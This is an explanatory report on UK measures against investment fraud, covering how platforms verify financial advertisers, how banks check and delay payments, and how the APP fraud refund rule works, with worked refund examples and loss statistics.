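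Fraudsters could defeat several of the measures by cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to a platform's reviewers and the scam page to customers. The reviewers may then approve the advert, and a moderator who checks it after a complaint may see the same harmless page. Ofcom lists cloaked pages among the signs of fraud, but the platform has to detect the cloaking first. It could visit the page from an ordinary UK phone connection, to look more like a real customer, and check again at random times after approving the advert.

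On search engines, only the first page an advert links to legally counts as part of the advert. A fraudster could therefore put a harmless article on that page and the scam behind a "continue" button. The search engine may still consider the second page when it judges the advert, if that information is reasonably available, but someone has to click the button to find it.

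## How platforms check financial advertisers, and whether it works

A platform that can't tell whether an advert is honest can still check whether the advertiser is allowed to sell investments. Ofcom calls this financial services verification, and it is measure H2 in the draft advertising codes. It would work roughly like Firm Checker, except that the platform would do the check instead of the consumer, before anyone saw the advert.

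Several large platforms already run a version of this check voluntarily. Their record since 2021 suggests that the check works well on advertisers who say they are selling financial products and poorly on those who don't.

### From advert to decision

H2 would apply to any paid-for advert that promotes, or could promote, a financial product, including investments, loans, insurance, pensions, debt advice and many cryptoassets. A platform could refuse all such adverts. If it accepts them, Ofcom's examples suggest the following steps:

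1. Find the financial advert, and the account posting it, before UK users can see it.
2. Collect the advertiser's legal and trading names, firm reference number (FRN), email address, phone number, registered address and website.
3. Look up the FRN on the Financial Services Register and compare the firm's details there with the ones the advertiser gave.
4. Email a one-time code to an address at the firm's registered domain (the part after the @), and ask the advertiser to enter it.
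5. Search the Warning List for the advertiser's name and contact details, and for the page the advert links to.
6. Let the advert run if the advertiser passes. Otherwise, hold it back and review it as suspected fraud.

Platforms could do some of this differently, but they would have to check both the Register and the Warning List, and confirm that the advertiser is the firm on the Register. If a platform found an unverified financial advert already running, it would suspend the advert while it checked the advertiser. An advertiser that failed the checks could appeal.

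An authorised firm that has passed wouldn't need to repeat the check for every advert. The platform would check again if the firm's authorisation changed, its account details changed significantly or there was suspicious activity on the account. This would save honest firms a lot of trouble, but it would also give fraudsters a strong reason to hijack verified accounts.

If a platform accepts only authorised firms, the Warning List adds less than the Register does. KnightPips would have failed at step 3 even without an FCA warning. The list is more useful against clone firms, because the FCA's warnings often include the fraudsters' own phone numbers and web addresses. The search has to allow for small differences in names, or an advertiser listed as "Smith Trading Ltd" could avoid a match by writing "Limited".

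### How the emailed code stops a clone

Suppose an authorised firm called Larkmoor Wealth has a website ending in ".co.uk". A fraudster copies its name, FRN and registered address from the Register, then buys the matching ".com" domain. A platform that checks only the name and FRN finds a match and runs the advert.

A platform that also compares websites will notice the difference, so a more careful fraudster enters the real firm's website as well. Every detail now matches because the fraudster copied them all from the record the platform checks. The platform then emails a code to an address at Larkmoor's real domain. The fraudster can't read it, so the advert never runs. Somebody at Larkmoor also receives a code they didn't request, which suggests that someone is impersonating the firm.

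This check works only if the platform takes the domain from the Register. If it sends the code to the address the advertiser typed in, the clone will receive it. The FCA leaves email addresses out of its automated data feed to prevent misuse, so a platform may need to look them up by hand.

A fraudster could still get the code by breaking into a Larkmoor mailbox, or by phoning an employee and pretending to work for the platform. An AI copy of a manager's voice might make that call more convincing. But the fraudster would have to do this separately for each firm, which is much harder than copying a public number.

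### Approved promotions and claimed exemptions

Section 21 allows unauthorised advertisers to promote investments if the promotion is approved or exempt. Under H2, each platform would decide whether to accept these advertisers.

An approval usually covers one advert, so the platform would verify only that advert. Suppose a small company uploads an advert for its bonds with a letter of approval from an authorised firm. The letter could be fake, so Ofcom suggests that the platform look up the approving firm, require that firm to pass verification too, and get its written confirmation.

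According to FX News Group's *Google offers $3M ads credit to FCA to protect consumers from scams*, Google lets authorised firms identify the web domains of companies whose marketing they approve. This saves work, but it ties the approval to a website rather than to the wording of an advert. A company whose domain has been identified might therefore be able to run an advert that its approver has never seen.

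Claimed exemptions are easier to deal with, because they rarely cover online adverts. The FCA told Ofcom that fraudsters still write "for high-net-worth investors only" on adverts that don't meet the conditions. Other fraudsters say the FCA itself has approved the promotion. Ofcom suggests that platforms ask for evidence that a claimed exemption applies.

The simplest policy is to accept only authorised firms, as many platforms already do. This excludes some lawful businesses, and a Google representative told a parliamentary inquiry that it could affect smaller ones, according to National Technology News' *Google says financial ad crackdown has impacted revenue*. But Ofcom expects few advertisers to rely on approvals or exemptions, so the harm to honest businesses is probably small compared with the work of checking each advertiser's claim.

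### The advert that nobody declares

All these checks depend on the platform knowing that an advert is financial. Advertisers are meant to declare this by ticking a box when they open an account or create an advert, but a fraudster can leave it unticked.

| Advertiser | Name and FRN | Other details | Emailed code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised firm | Match | Match | Received | Advert runs |
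| Clone using its own website | Match | Don't match | Not received | Blocked |
| Clone copying every detail | Match | Match | Not received | Blocked |
| Unauthorised firm with no approval or exemption | No record | – | – | Blocked |
| Any fraudster whose advert the platform doesn't recognise as financial | No check | No check | No check | Advert runs |

Ofcom accepts that H2 will be effective only if platforms can detect financial adverts, and that they can't rely on advertisers' declarations alone. It expects software to screen every advert, because the platforms carry millions a year, too many for people to review. But the July drafts don't include the measure recommending that software. As drafted, H2 would require platforms to explain how they find financial adverts, but would set no standard for how many they must find.

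Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025), which began as the consultation on users' posts, is now a final statement, so Ofcom no longer has to wait for its decisions on those posts. If H2 still took effect before the detection measure, platforms would have a thorough procedure for checking advertisers but no specific requirement to use software to find dishonest ones.

### Do AI-written variants make detection harder?

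Detection software for H2 only has to identify whether an advert is about a financial product, which is easier than determining whether the advert is true or made by AI. Rewording therefore helps fraudsters less than it might seem. A hundred AI-written versions of "earn 10% a week" are all recognisably about making money, so software that analyses meaning should catch nearly all of them, even if software that searches for exact copies doesn't.

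Software that recognises 95% of such adverts would still let through about five in every hundred, which may be too many. A platform could suspend an account after rejecting its first few adverts. A fraudster would then have to spread the adverts across many accounts, so the separate checks on new and banned account holders would make H2 more effective.

Disguised adverts are a bigger problem than reworded ones. An advert can show a politician storming out of a television studio, offer a free course or invite people to join a chat group, with the investment mentioned only later. In Kate's case, the fake Farage spoke the offer, so software would have had to analyse the speech as well as any on-screen text. If the pitch comes only in a private message after the click, the advert may contain nothing financial.

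AI makes it cheaper for fraudsters to produce adverts and web pages that look harmless. A platform can respond by screening more broadly, but it will then block more honest advertisers, such as a publisher selling a book about household budgets. These advertisers could appeal, but might miss the week they wanted to advertise.

The evidence Ofcom cites for H2 doesn't measure how well detection copes with AI-written or disguised adverts. Meta approved an undeclared test advert that didn't hide what it was selling, so fraudsters in Britain may not have needed much disguise so far.

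### What happened after Google started checking

Google announced its UK policy in *Further measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* and began enforcing it on 6 September 2021. Financial advertisers had to show that they were authorised by the FCA or qualified for a limited exemption. Google verified an advertiser's identity, confirmed its entry on the Register and issued a certificate. The policy had gaps, such as credit repair, according to MoneySavingExpert, which also reported that debt services and cryptocurrencies had separate checks. Google has since extended financial verification to 42 countries, according to PPC Land (2026).

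FX News Group's *Meta, Microsoft and Twitter to publish only FCA approved financial services adverts* reported that the three companies would follow in requiring financial advertisers to have FCA authorisation, each on its own timetable. Under the government's 2023 Online Fraud Charter, a voluntary agreement with technology companies, signatories that sold advertising were also expected to confirm that regulated UK financial companies were authorised before showing their adverts. Ofcom expects platforms to keep honouring the charter while they wait for the codes.

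The early results seemed excellent. The FCA's *Reducing and preventing financial crime* (2024) reports "close to a 100% reduction in illegal paid-for ads" since Google introduced its policy. Ofcom describes this as an initial reduction on Google and treats it as strong evidence for verification.

The FCA gave no counts, dates or method with the figure, and its wording leaves some doubt about which platforms the figure covers. City A.M.'s *FCA urges Big Tech to crack down on fraud* reported it as a fall after the agreement with Google, Microsoft, Meta, X and TikTok. Google's *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* claimed only a "pronounced decline" in reports of adverts for financial scams.

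Even so, it is hard to think of another reason why illegal adverts would almost disappear after a new check began. The policy probably removed most of the adverts the FCA was finding at the time. It may have been less effective against disguised adverts, which the FCA would also have found harder to spot.

The problem had at least partly returned by October 2024. Seers (2024), in *Google is allowing ‘aggressive’ financial ads from unauthorized UK firms*, reported that the FCA had described a trend of unauthorised firms placing aggressive promotions, particularly through TikTok and paid-for Google adverts. Without counts, it is unclear how much of its earlier progress Google had lost. Fraudsters may have needed time to learn how to avoid the check.

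### Meta's 1,052 illegal adverts

Meta made its commitment in 2022. Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026), published on 18 March, reported that the FCA tested this commitment by searching Meta's platforms for adverts for currency trading and contracts for difference during one week in November 2025. It found 1,052 from advertisers who weren't authorised to promote these products. About 590 of these adverts (56%) came from advertisers the FCA had already reported to Meta.

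The FCA repeated the exercise for a week in December. A person familiar with its work told Reuters that a small number of repeat offenders had again placed most of the illegal adverts, but gave no figures.

The review shows that Meta's checks missed at least 1,052 illegal adverts in a week. The share they missed is unknown, because Reuters couldn't establish how many adverts for these products ran in total and Meta didn't respond when asked. Some of the 1,052 may have come from real overseas brokers with no permission to advertise in the UK, so not all were necessarily scams. The review also left out crypto and most other investments, so the total number of illegal financial adverts was probably higher.

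Meta has less excuse for the repeat offenders than for the total number of illegal adverts, because the FCA had already given it these advertisers' details. Disguised adverts from unknown advertisers are harder to recognise. In the FCA's April 2026 check, two-thirds of the illegal adverts came from names on the Warning List, which suggests that the November result wasn't a fluke.

Meta's spokesman, Ryan Daniels, told Reuters the company fights scams aggressively and acts on the vast majority of reports within days. He said any suggestion that it ignored the FCA's reports misrepresented its efforts. Meta also said advertisers themselves are responsible for obeying the law.

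The FCA and Meta had already disagreed about how quickly Meta acts on takedown requests. The FCA's Lucy Castledine told MPs that Meta took six weeks to act on requests from a "week of action" in October 2024, according to News Sniffer's *Meta slowest to remove scam content, says City watchdog*. Meta replied that this was an isolated incident affecting a few reports, and that its median response time from January 2024 to April 2025 was under three days (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Meta on delays to compliance reported by the FCA* (2025)). Both could be right, because a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

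Even a three-day response is too slow to stop a determined fraudster. Good Money Guide's *Why the FCA cannot force social media networks to remove scam ads* reports that Castledine has described "lifeboat accounts", duplicates that post identical material within 24 hours of a removal. Checking advertisers before their adverts run would do more good than removing the adverts a little faster.

Reuters also published findings from Reset Tech, a digital rights group that searched Meta's advert library over two weeks for adverts mentioning Barclays, HSBC or Revolut. Reset Tech classed 51.1% of the 2,913 adverts it found as likely scams because they had at least three warning signs, such as impossible returns or fake endorsements. Meta called the criteria subjective and said Reset Tech hadn't verified that any of the adverts were scams. The search covered only adverts that mentioned these three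 banks, so the figure can't be applied to all financial adverts on Meta.

Advertising revenue may partly explain Meta's record. Horwitz (2025) reported internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. The projection was worldwide and included much more than investment fraud, but it suggests how much revenue strict checks could cost Meta. Google told the parliamentary inquiry that its UK policy had reduced its revenue.

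Meta says verified advertisers provided 70% of its advertising revenue in 2025, up from 55% at the end of 2024. This is progress, but verifying an advertiser's identity doesn't establish that they are allowed to sell investments.

### The same advert in Britain and Australia

A Reuters reporter tested Meta's checks by creating a Facebook advert that offered returns of 10% a week. At that rate, £1,000 would grow to about £142,000 in a year. Reuters submitted the advert in Britain and Australia, and both times Meta asked the reporter to tick a box if it was for financial services. The reporter left the box unticked, as a scammer would.

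Meta approved the British advert without asking anything else, and Reuters withdrew it shortly afterwards. In Australia, Meta blocked the advert and asked for proof that the Australian financial regulator had authorised Reuters.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 requires platforms to verify that financial advertisers are licensed and to take steps to identify scam adverts. Companies that fail to detect scams face fines of up to A$50 million. Britain had no equivalent penalty for paid-for adverts. Meta told Reuters that it had caught the Australian advert because of "enhancements" to its process there, but didn't say what they were.

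The test shows that Meta was able to recognise an undeclared financial advert, because it did so in Australia. It can't show how often Meta does so in either country, since Reuters tried only one advert in each. Meta might also have caught the British advert later if Reuters had left it running. The threat of a fine could plausibly explain the difference, but a few hundred test adverts, randomly assigned to the two countries, would be much better evidence. Ofcom cites the same test to support its view that Australian checks have stopped adverts that Britain's voluntary system missed, so its view isn't independent confirmation.

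Taiwan's figure is more impressive, but less information is available about it. In 2024 Taiwan required advertising platforms to verify the identities and licences of financial advertisers. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that investment scam adverts then fell by 96%.

Ofcom cites this figure but warns that the ministry didn't specify its definitions or baseline, so the fall might partly reflect changes in how people detected or reported the adverts, or in how visible they were. For example, if fraudsters disguised their adverts so that nobody recognised them as investment scams, the number would fall even though people still saw them. Taiwan's experience is encouraging and fits what the FCA saw after Google's policy began, but it doesn't mean Britain should expect a 96% fall.

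### What verification would cost

Ofcom estimates that H2 would cost a platform £77,200 to £154,000 to set up, and £11,400 to £22,800 a year after that.

| Task | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish the policy | £31,600–£62,800 | – |
| Connect to the Financial Services Register | £22,800–£45,600 | £5,700–£11,400 |
| Build a Warning List search | £22,800–£45,600 | £5,700–£11,400 |
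| Email codes to 1,000 advertisers | – | Under £100 |

Many large platforms would pay less because they already check advertisers who declare themselves. For a company of Meta's size, these sums are tiny.

The cost estimates also leave out the most expensive work. Ofcom hasn't yet estimated the cost of software that screens every advert, and it didn't estimate the cost of checking approvals and exemptions because these vary too much from case to case. The platforms would also lose revenue from the adverts they refused. Martin Lewis told Reuters that companies could stop the scammers by spending enough money, and that the answer was to make it worth their while.

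### Did the fraud move elsewhere?

*The prevalence of online fraud*, a 2024 article by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators that includes Ofcom and the FCA, says the platforms' policies had significantly reduced paid-for scam adverts. But it adds that scams remained "too prevalent" in material the policies didn't cover, including ordinary posts and influencer marketing.

This doesn't prove that fraudsters moved from adverts to posts. Scam posts were already common before the policies, and showing a shift would require counts of both adverts and posts from before and after them. The 2024 complaints about TikTok are consistent with fraudsters moving between platforms, but they may also reflect TikTok's growing popularity overall.

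Total fraud figures give a rough idea of how much the checks helped. In 2022, the first full year of Google's policy, the number of investment fraud victims grew by 28% and losses by 53%, according to the FCA. In 2023, losses fell by 40% while the number of victims rose by another 4.3%. Losses in 2023 were therefore about 8% lower than in 2021, and the number of victims was about a third higher.

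The number of victims rose in 2022 even though illegal adverts on Google had fallen by nearly 100%, so either most victims were already coming from elsewhere or fraudsters soon found other ways to reach people. The figures don't show that the policy failed, because the increase might have been larger without it, but they suggest that removing nearly all illegal adverts from one platform can have a much smaller effect on the number of people who lose money.

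## How banks check payments and refund victims

Fraudsters can still reach victims through posts, messages and phone calls after a platform removes their scam adverts. They often need the victim to make a bank transfer, which gives the victim's bank a chance to stop the fraud before the money leaves. If the bank doesn't stop it, it may have to refund the customer.

### Checking the name on the account

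When a customer pays someone new, the bank normally compares the name they type with the name on the receiving account, a check called Confirmation of Payee. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering around 90% of transfers over Faster Payments, which handles most everyday UK bank transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. Two expansions followed, in October 2023 and October 2024, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a review commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR).

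The name check works best when a fraudster diverts a payment meant for somebody else. Suppose a fraudster clones an authorised firm, Larkmoor Wealth, and tells a victim to pay into J. Brown's account. If the victim types "Larkmoor Wealth", the bank warns that the names don't match. But the fraudster might say that Brown is the firm's settlement agent. If the victim then types "J. Brown", the names match and the bank gives no warning.

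A name match shows who owns an account but not whether the owner is honest, so KnightPips wouldn't have needed an excuse if it had opened a UK account in its own name.

Losses have shifted towards frauds that the name check can't catch. In 2020, more than half of APP fraud losses came from payments that criminals diverted from the intended recipient. By 2025, under a quarter did, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Losses from scams in which victims paid the person or firm they meant to pay rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million, and investment scams made up about half of that.

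AI-made identity documents may help criminals open accounts in suitable names. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the anti-fraud companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say criminals also use deepfakes when opening accounts, but neither gives a figure for how often this works.

### Warnings and questions from staff

Banks also show warnings on screen, ask what a payment is for and sometimes ring the customer. UK Finance accepts that a customer who believes in an investment is likely to ignore the warnings. The first payments are small and look normal to the bank, and by the time the amounts grow, the customer has already paid the same account several times. The average investment scam case in 2025 involved nearly four payments.

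Some fraudsters prepare their victims for the bank's objections, as Daniel did with Kate, and others tell victims how to answer the bank's questions. If a customer says the money is for a new kitchen, the bank may show a warning about rogue builders, which the customer knows is irrelevant. A scammer who is messaging the victim during the payment could paste the bank's questions into a chatbot and send back a plausible answer within seconds.

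Staff therefore do better with questions the scammer hasn't coached the customer to answer, such as how they first heard of the firm, or whether anyone has told them what to say to the bank. Banks told Frontier that their specialist teams often had to speak to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". Some banks now choose whom to question based on the type of scam and the customer's risk, instead of relying on simple payment-size limits.

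Staff in bank branches can call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their branch in April 2025 because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers in a van and were waiting outside. It is much harder to arrest a scam adviser who claims to be in Munich, and victims who pay through an app don't meet branch staff.

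### Delaying or refusing a payment

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, if its contract with the customer allows, a bank can refuse an unlawful payment even when the customer still wants to make it. Banks commonly do so, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023).

Since 30 October 2024, amendments to those regulations have also let a bank hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days, rather than the normal limit of the end of the next business day. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has defrauded the customer, and it must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

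A delay is most useful against a scam that depends on urgency. Daniel wanted Kate to buy oil while the price was rising, and his story would have been less persuasive four days later. But a delay also gives the scammer four more days to coach the victim, so the bank needs to talk to the victim during that time.

One payment firm told Frontier that it had started holding riskier payments before releasing them, and had also introduced new detection software, clearer name-check messages and better warnings. Its fraud losses were about 50% below its forecast. The firm made all these changes together and wrote the forecast itself, so the result doesn't show how much the holds contributed.

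Holds also inconvenience honest customers. Frontier found that the extra checks mainly affected riskier payments, such as transfers abroad or to crypto exchanges, and saw little evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses.

### How much fraud banks prevent

Banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, such as criminals using stolen card numbers, according to UK Finance. That was 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way. The figure excludes APP fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the banks talked out of a fake investment.

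The newest figures have the same gap. Banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, according to BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%*. UK Finance reported £870 million for the first half of 2025. Cases and losses of unauthorised fraud also fell, which suggests that criminals may have made fewer attempts, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that banks are doing worse. APP fraud losses rose by 22%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

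The Banking Protocol figures come closer to measuring the scams that banks interrupt. In 2025, branch staff made 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme. UK Finance says this saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. That is about a tenth of the £576.4 million that APP fraud victims lost that year. The scheme covers scams by doorstep builders as well as fake investments, but it doesn't cover fraud that banks prevent online or by phone.

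### What the refund rule covers

Since 7 October 2024, the reimbursement requirement has obliged banks and other payment firms to refund most consumer victims of APP fraud. The table gives its main terms, from the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). The limit and the excess had not changed by 30 July, when the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) last updated its refund figures.

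| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Payments covered | Faster Payments and CHAPS transfers between UK accounts, made on or after 7 October 2024 |
| Who can claim | Individuals, very small businesses and small charities |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | Up to £100, if the sending bank chooses to charge it |
| Time to claim | 13 months from the last payment in the scam |
| Time to decide | Five business days, or up to 35 if the bank needs more information |
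| Who pays | The sending bank refunds the customer, then claims half from the receiving bank |

The refund rule applies only if the money went to an account that the customer didn't control. It doesn't cover payments abroad, payments in cryptocurrency, or transfers between two accounts at the same bank, as Which? points out.

The biggest change for the banks was splitting the cost of refunds between the sending and receiving bank. Before October 2024, the receiving bank generally paid nothing, even though it had provided the account that the fraudster used. It now has a direct financial reason to look for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money, and to check new customers' documents more carefully.

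A victim should ring their bank as soon as they suspect fraud. The bank then has two hours to notify the receiving bank, which may be able to freeze whatever money is left, though often there isn't much. Under the new rule, sending banks have recovered 16% of the money in claims that qualify for a refund, according to Frontier. The customer's refund doesn't depend on this recovery.

A claim can take longer than the five-day deadline suggests, because the bank may stop the clock while it waits for information. If it asks the customer a question on the third day and gets an answer a week later, it still has two days left. It can stop the clock as often as it needs to, but only for specified reasons, such as checking whether the customer is vulnerable or getting evidence from the receiving bank. It must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day and explain its decision in writing.

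In the rule's first 18 months, banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within the limit of 35 business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

### When a bank can refuse

A bank can refuse to refund someone who lies about being scammed. It can also refuse if the customer has a private dispute with a genuine supplier, which the PSR calls a civil dispute. The bank doesn't have to refund a bad investment, such as bonds bought from a real company that later failed.

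Scammers benefit from making fraud look like a poor investment, because a victim who believes them may never make a claim. A caller told Kate that a "poor investment" had used up her £200. The test is whether somebody deceived the customer about who they were paying or what the payment was for. A fake trading site with made-up prices meets that test, even if it shows the missing money as a trading loss.

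The remaining exception is for gross negligence, and it covers only four things that banks can expect of their customers:

- They take account of specific warnings about the payment from their bank or an authority such as the police.
- They report the scam promptly once they learn of it or suspect it.
- They answer reasonable questions about their claim.
- They agree to a police report if the bank asks.

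To refuse a refund because a customer broke one of these rules, the bank must prove that the customer did so through "a significant degree of carelessness", which is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. The Payment Systems Regulator also bars banks from adding rules in their contracts or making customers prove that they were careful.

The gross negligence exception and the excess don't apply to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) sets this condition, so a vulnerable customer isn't automatically exempt. The vulnerability can be temporary, as when someone whose husband has just died falls for an investment scam they might have recognised a year earlier. The £85,000 limit still applies to vulnerable customers.

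A customer who disagrees with a refusal can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the Ombudsman orders a refund after a claim has closed, the receiving bank doesn't have to share the cost, so the customer's bank has a reason to avoid wrongly rejecting claims.

### Deepfakes, ignored warnings and Firm Checker

Believing a convincing deepfake isn't gross negligence in itself, because customers have no duty to recognise a fake. The PSR's guidance doesn't mention deepfakes, but it requires banks to consider how complex the scam was and whether the scammer had manipulated the customer. A convincing deepfake should therefore help the customer's claim. Most people in experiments can barely spot deepfakes, so it would be hard to call a customer grossly negligent for missing one.

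Ignoring a bank's warning can count against a customer, but how much depends on the warning. A bank can't rely on a standard message that appears with almost every new payment. It would have a much stronger case if staff had phoned the customer to say that the FCA had warned people about KnightPips and that this payment was almost certainly a scam. Even then, the bank would have to consider how much influence the scammer had over the customer, and whether it should have stopped the payment itself.

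It is less clear whether a customer who lied about the payment's purpose on a scammer's instructions would get a refund. The customer's duty to answer the bank's questions covers questions about the claim after the fraud, not questions before the payment. The bank would probably have to argue that the lie showed disregard for its warning. The customer could reply that the scammer told them to lie, and that the lie led the bank to show the wrong warning.

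A bank shouldn't refuse a refund because the victim didn't use Firm Checker, since using it isn't one of the four requirements. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) also tells banks not to rely on warnings that are only published on a public website, which seems to cover the FCA's Warning List. The authorities named in the exception are the police and the National Crime Agency, not the FCA, though the PSR can add others.

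Firm Checker could still matter if the bank mentions it. If the bank explains why it suspects a particular payment and asks the customer to look up the firm first, a customer who refuses and pays anyway has ignored a specific warning. The bank could try to rely on that to refuse a refund.

### Two refunds worked through

Suppose a customer uses Faster Payments to send £28,188, the FCA's average loss for investment fraud, to a fraudster's account at another UK bank. The customer isn't vulnerable, and their bank charges the full excess.

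- The customer gets £28,188 − £100 = £28,088.
- Each bank pays £28,088 ÷ 2 = £14,044.

If the sending bank decides not to charge the excess, the customer gets the full £28,188. The receiving bank still pays only £14,044, because the banks always calculate the split as if there were a £100 excess. The sending bank pays the other £14,144. If the customer had paid into accounts at two banks, those banks would share the £14,044 in proportion to their parts of the refund.

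Suppose another customer sends a fraudster £120,000 in two transfers of £60,000. Both transfers belong to the same claim, so a single £85,000 limit covers them. If there is no excess, the customer gets £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks each pay about £42,500. The customer loses the other £35,000 unless the sending bank chooses to refund it. The receiving bank doesn't have to contribute to any refund above the limit.

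Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code before the rule, and these banks have refunded an average of 37% of the money above the limit, according to Frontier. Some refunded nearly all of it and others none, so the customer in this example could lose almost nothing or the whole £35,000, depending on their bank.

More than 99% of claims that qualify for a refund are below the limit, and it covers more than 95% of the money in them. These figures are for all kinds of APP fraud, most of which are small purchase scams, so the limit probably matters more to victims of investment fraud, some of whom lose a pension. The PSR set the limit at the amount that the FSCS then protected in a failed bank, but it doesn't rise automatically when the FSCS protects more.

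### How much victims get back

The share of losses that banks refund ranges from 48% to 88%, depending on which losses are included.

| Source and period | Losses included | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | Claims that banks accepted as qualifying | 88% |
| Frontier, January to September 2025 | Almost all UK APP fraud by Faster Payments | 65% |
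| UK Finance, 2025 | All APP fraud, including payments abroad and by businesses | 61% |
| UK Finance, 2025 | Investment scams | 48% |

The 88% figure leaves out claims that banks decided didn't qualify, so it doesn't show a customer's overall chance of getting their money back. Of about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, roughly 301,500 qualified. Banks may have been right to reject many of the others, such as disputes with genuine shops, but some came from real victims whose payments the rule didn't cover.

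The Payment Systems Regulator has also said that firms refund 97% of losses on claims within the rule. The unrefunded losses in the 88% figure include the excess, any money above £85,000, and individual payments that banks rejected within a successful claim. The 97% figure probably leaves some of these out.

Investment fraud victims get back a smaller share of their losses than most other fraud victims, and the rule hasn't visibly improved this. The percentages below are based on UK Finance's totals for money lost and money returned.

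| Type of scam | Returned in 2023 | Returned in 2024 | Returned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 65% | 61% | 78% |
| Romance | 63% | 62% | 67% |
| Investment | 55% | 46% | 48% |
| All APP fraud | 62% | 56% | 61% |

Banks returned £106.5 million to victims of investment fraud in 2025, up from £59 million in 2023. But losses grew faster, so the amount victims didn't get back rose from about £49 million to £115 million.

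Timing explains part of the difference in refund rates between investment and purchase scams. Someone who orders a phone that never arrives knows within days, while many of the investment cases banks recorded in 2025 will have involved payments made before October 2024, which the new rule doesn't cover. If timing is the main reason, the refund rate for investment scams should rise noticeably in the 2026 figures. If it stays near half, the more likely reason is that investment victims send more of their money by routes the rule doesn't cover.

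Banks returned £106.5 million to investment fraud victims, which is 48% of the £221.5 million in losses that UK Finance recorded. That percentage overstates how much victims recover overall, because people told Report Fraud they had lost £879.8 million. The amount banks returned is about 12% of that total.

### Differences between banks

Among the firms that Frontier studied, those that had signed the old voluntary code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses to APP fraud, and the others refunded between 21% and 45%. Most firms outside the code had improved their refund rates since the rule began, one of them by around 45 percentage points.

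Frontier warns against using these figures to rank firms. Some firms recorded their data differently, and a firm whose customers send a lot of money to crypto exchanges will have a low rate even if it follows the rule perfectly.

But firms also make different decisions about similar customers. One rejected more than 25% of its cases for lack of care by the customer, while others never used that exception. The share of claims in which firms judged the customer vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. Differences between customers could explain some of that 19-fold gap, but probably not all of it. Firms outside the old code charged an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at firms that had signed it.

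Rates of complaints to the Ombudsman also differed between firms. At most firms, complaints equalled about 1% or 2% of claims, but at four firms outside the old code they equalled between 4% and 13%. When a bank refuses a victim a refund, another bank or the Ombudsman might have decided differently.

### Has the rule reduced fraud?

The evaluation found that UK consumers lost about 21% less each month to APP fraud through Faster Payments in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell more sharply as a share of all the money people sent, from £181 to £116 in every £1 million, because payment volumes were growing.

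Frontier compared April to December 2023 with the 12 months from October 2024 and adjusted for the summer peak in fraud. It had no comparison group because the rule applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not reduce them at all.

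Part of this pattern could be chance, since firms with an unusually bad year tend to look better the next year whatever they do. But chance is less likely to explain all of it, because firms that had previously refunded few customers said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had prompted new spending on fraud prevention. One called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

Frontier estimates that the rule also costs firms £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That benefit could disappear if the rule pushed fraudsters towards payments it doesn't cover, such as payments abroad, where losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, and also reduced slower scams that victims haven't yet reported, the result would be between a £4 million loss and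 an £8 million gain.

Frontier still thinks the benefits exceed the costs, because APP fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly through fraudsters' use of AI. This is plausible, but nobody can say how much fraud would have grown.

None of this shows whether the rule has reduced investment fraud. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier counted only losses from scams that victims reported within six months. Refundee, which represents fraud victims, gave Frontier figures suggesting that victims take 18 months on average to report investment scams. The evaluation therefore misses many investment scams, and Frontier says it can't yet judge the trend.

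UK Finance makes the same criticism more bluntly, saying the evaluation will under-report investment and romance scams. UK Finance's own figures show that APP fraud losses rose 19% in 2025, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the case. Frontier argues that the rise in investment scams in that data probably reflects payments made before the rule.

Both sets of figures can be right, but Frontier's explanation becomes less convincing over time. APP losses rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, well over a year after the rule took effect. Old cases could still account for some of that increase. If investment losses keep growing through 2027, it will be hard to argue that the rule is preventing much of this type of fraud.

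The reporting delay could also leave victims without refunds, because banks can reject claims made more than 13 months after the last payment. The evaluation couldn't measure how many people this affects because it covered only the rule's first 12 months.

### Are customers less careful?

Economists would expect some people to take more risks if they know their bank will refund them. The PSR allowed the £100 excess partly for this reason, though £100 is unlikely to make someone about to send £28,000 more careful.

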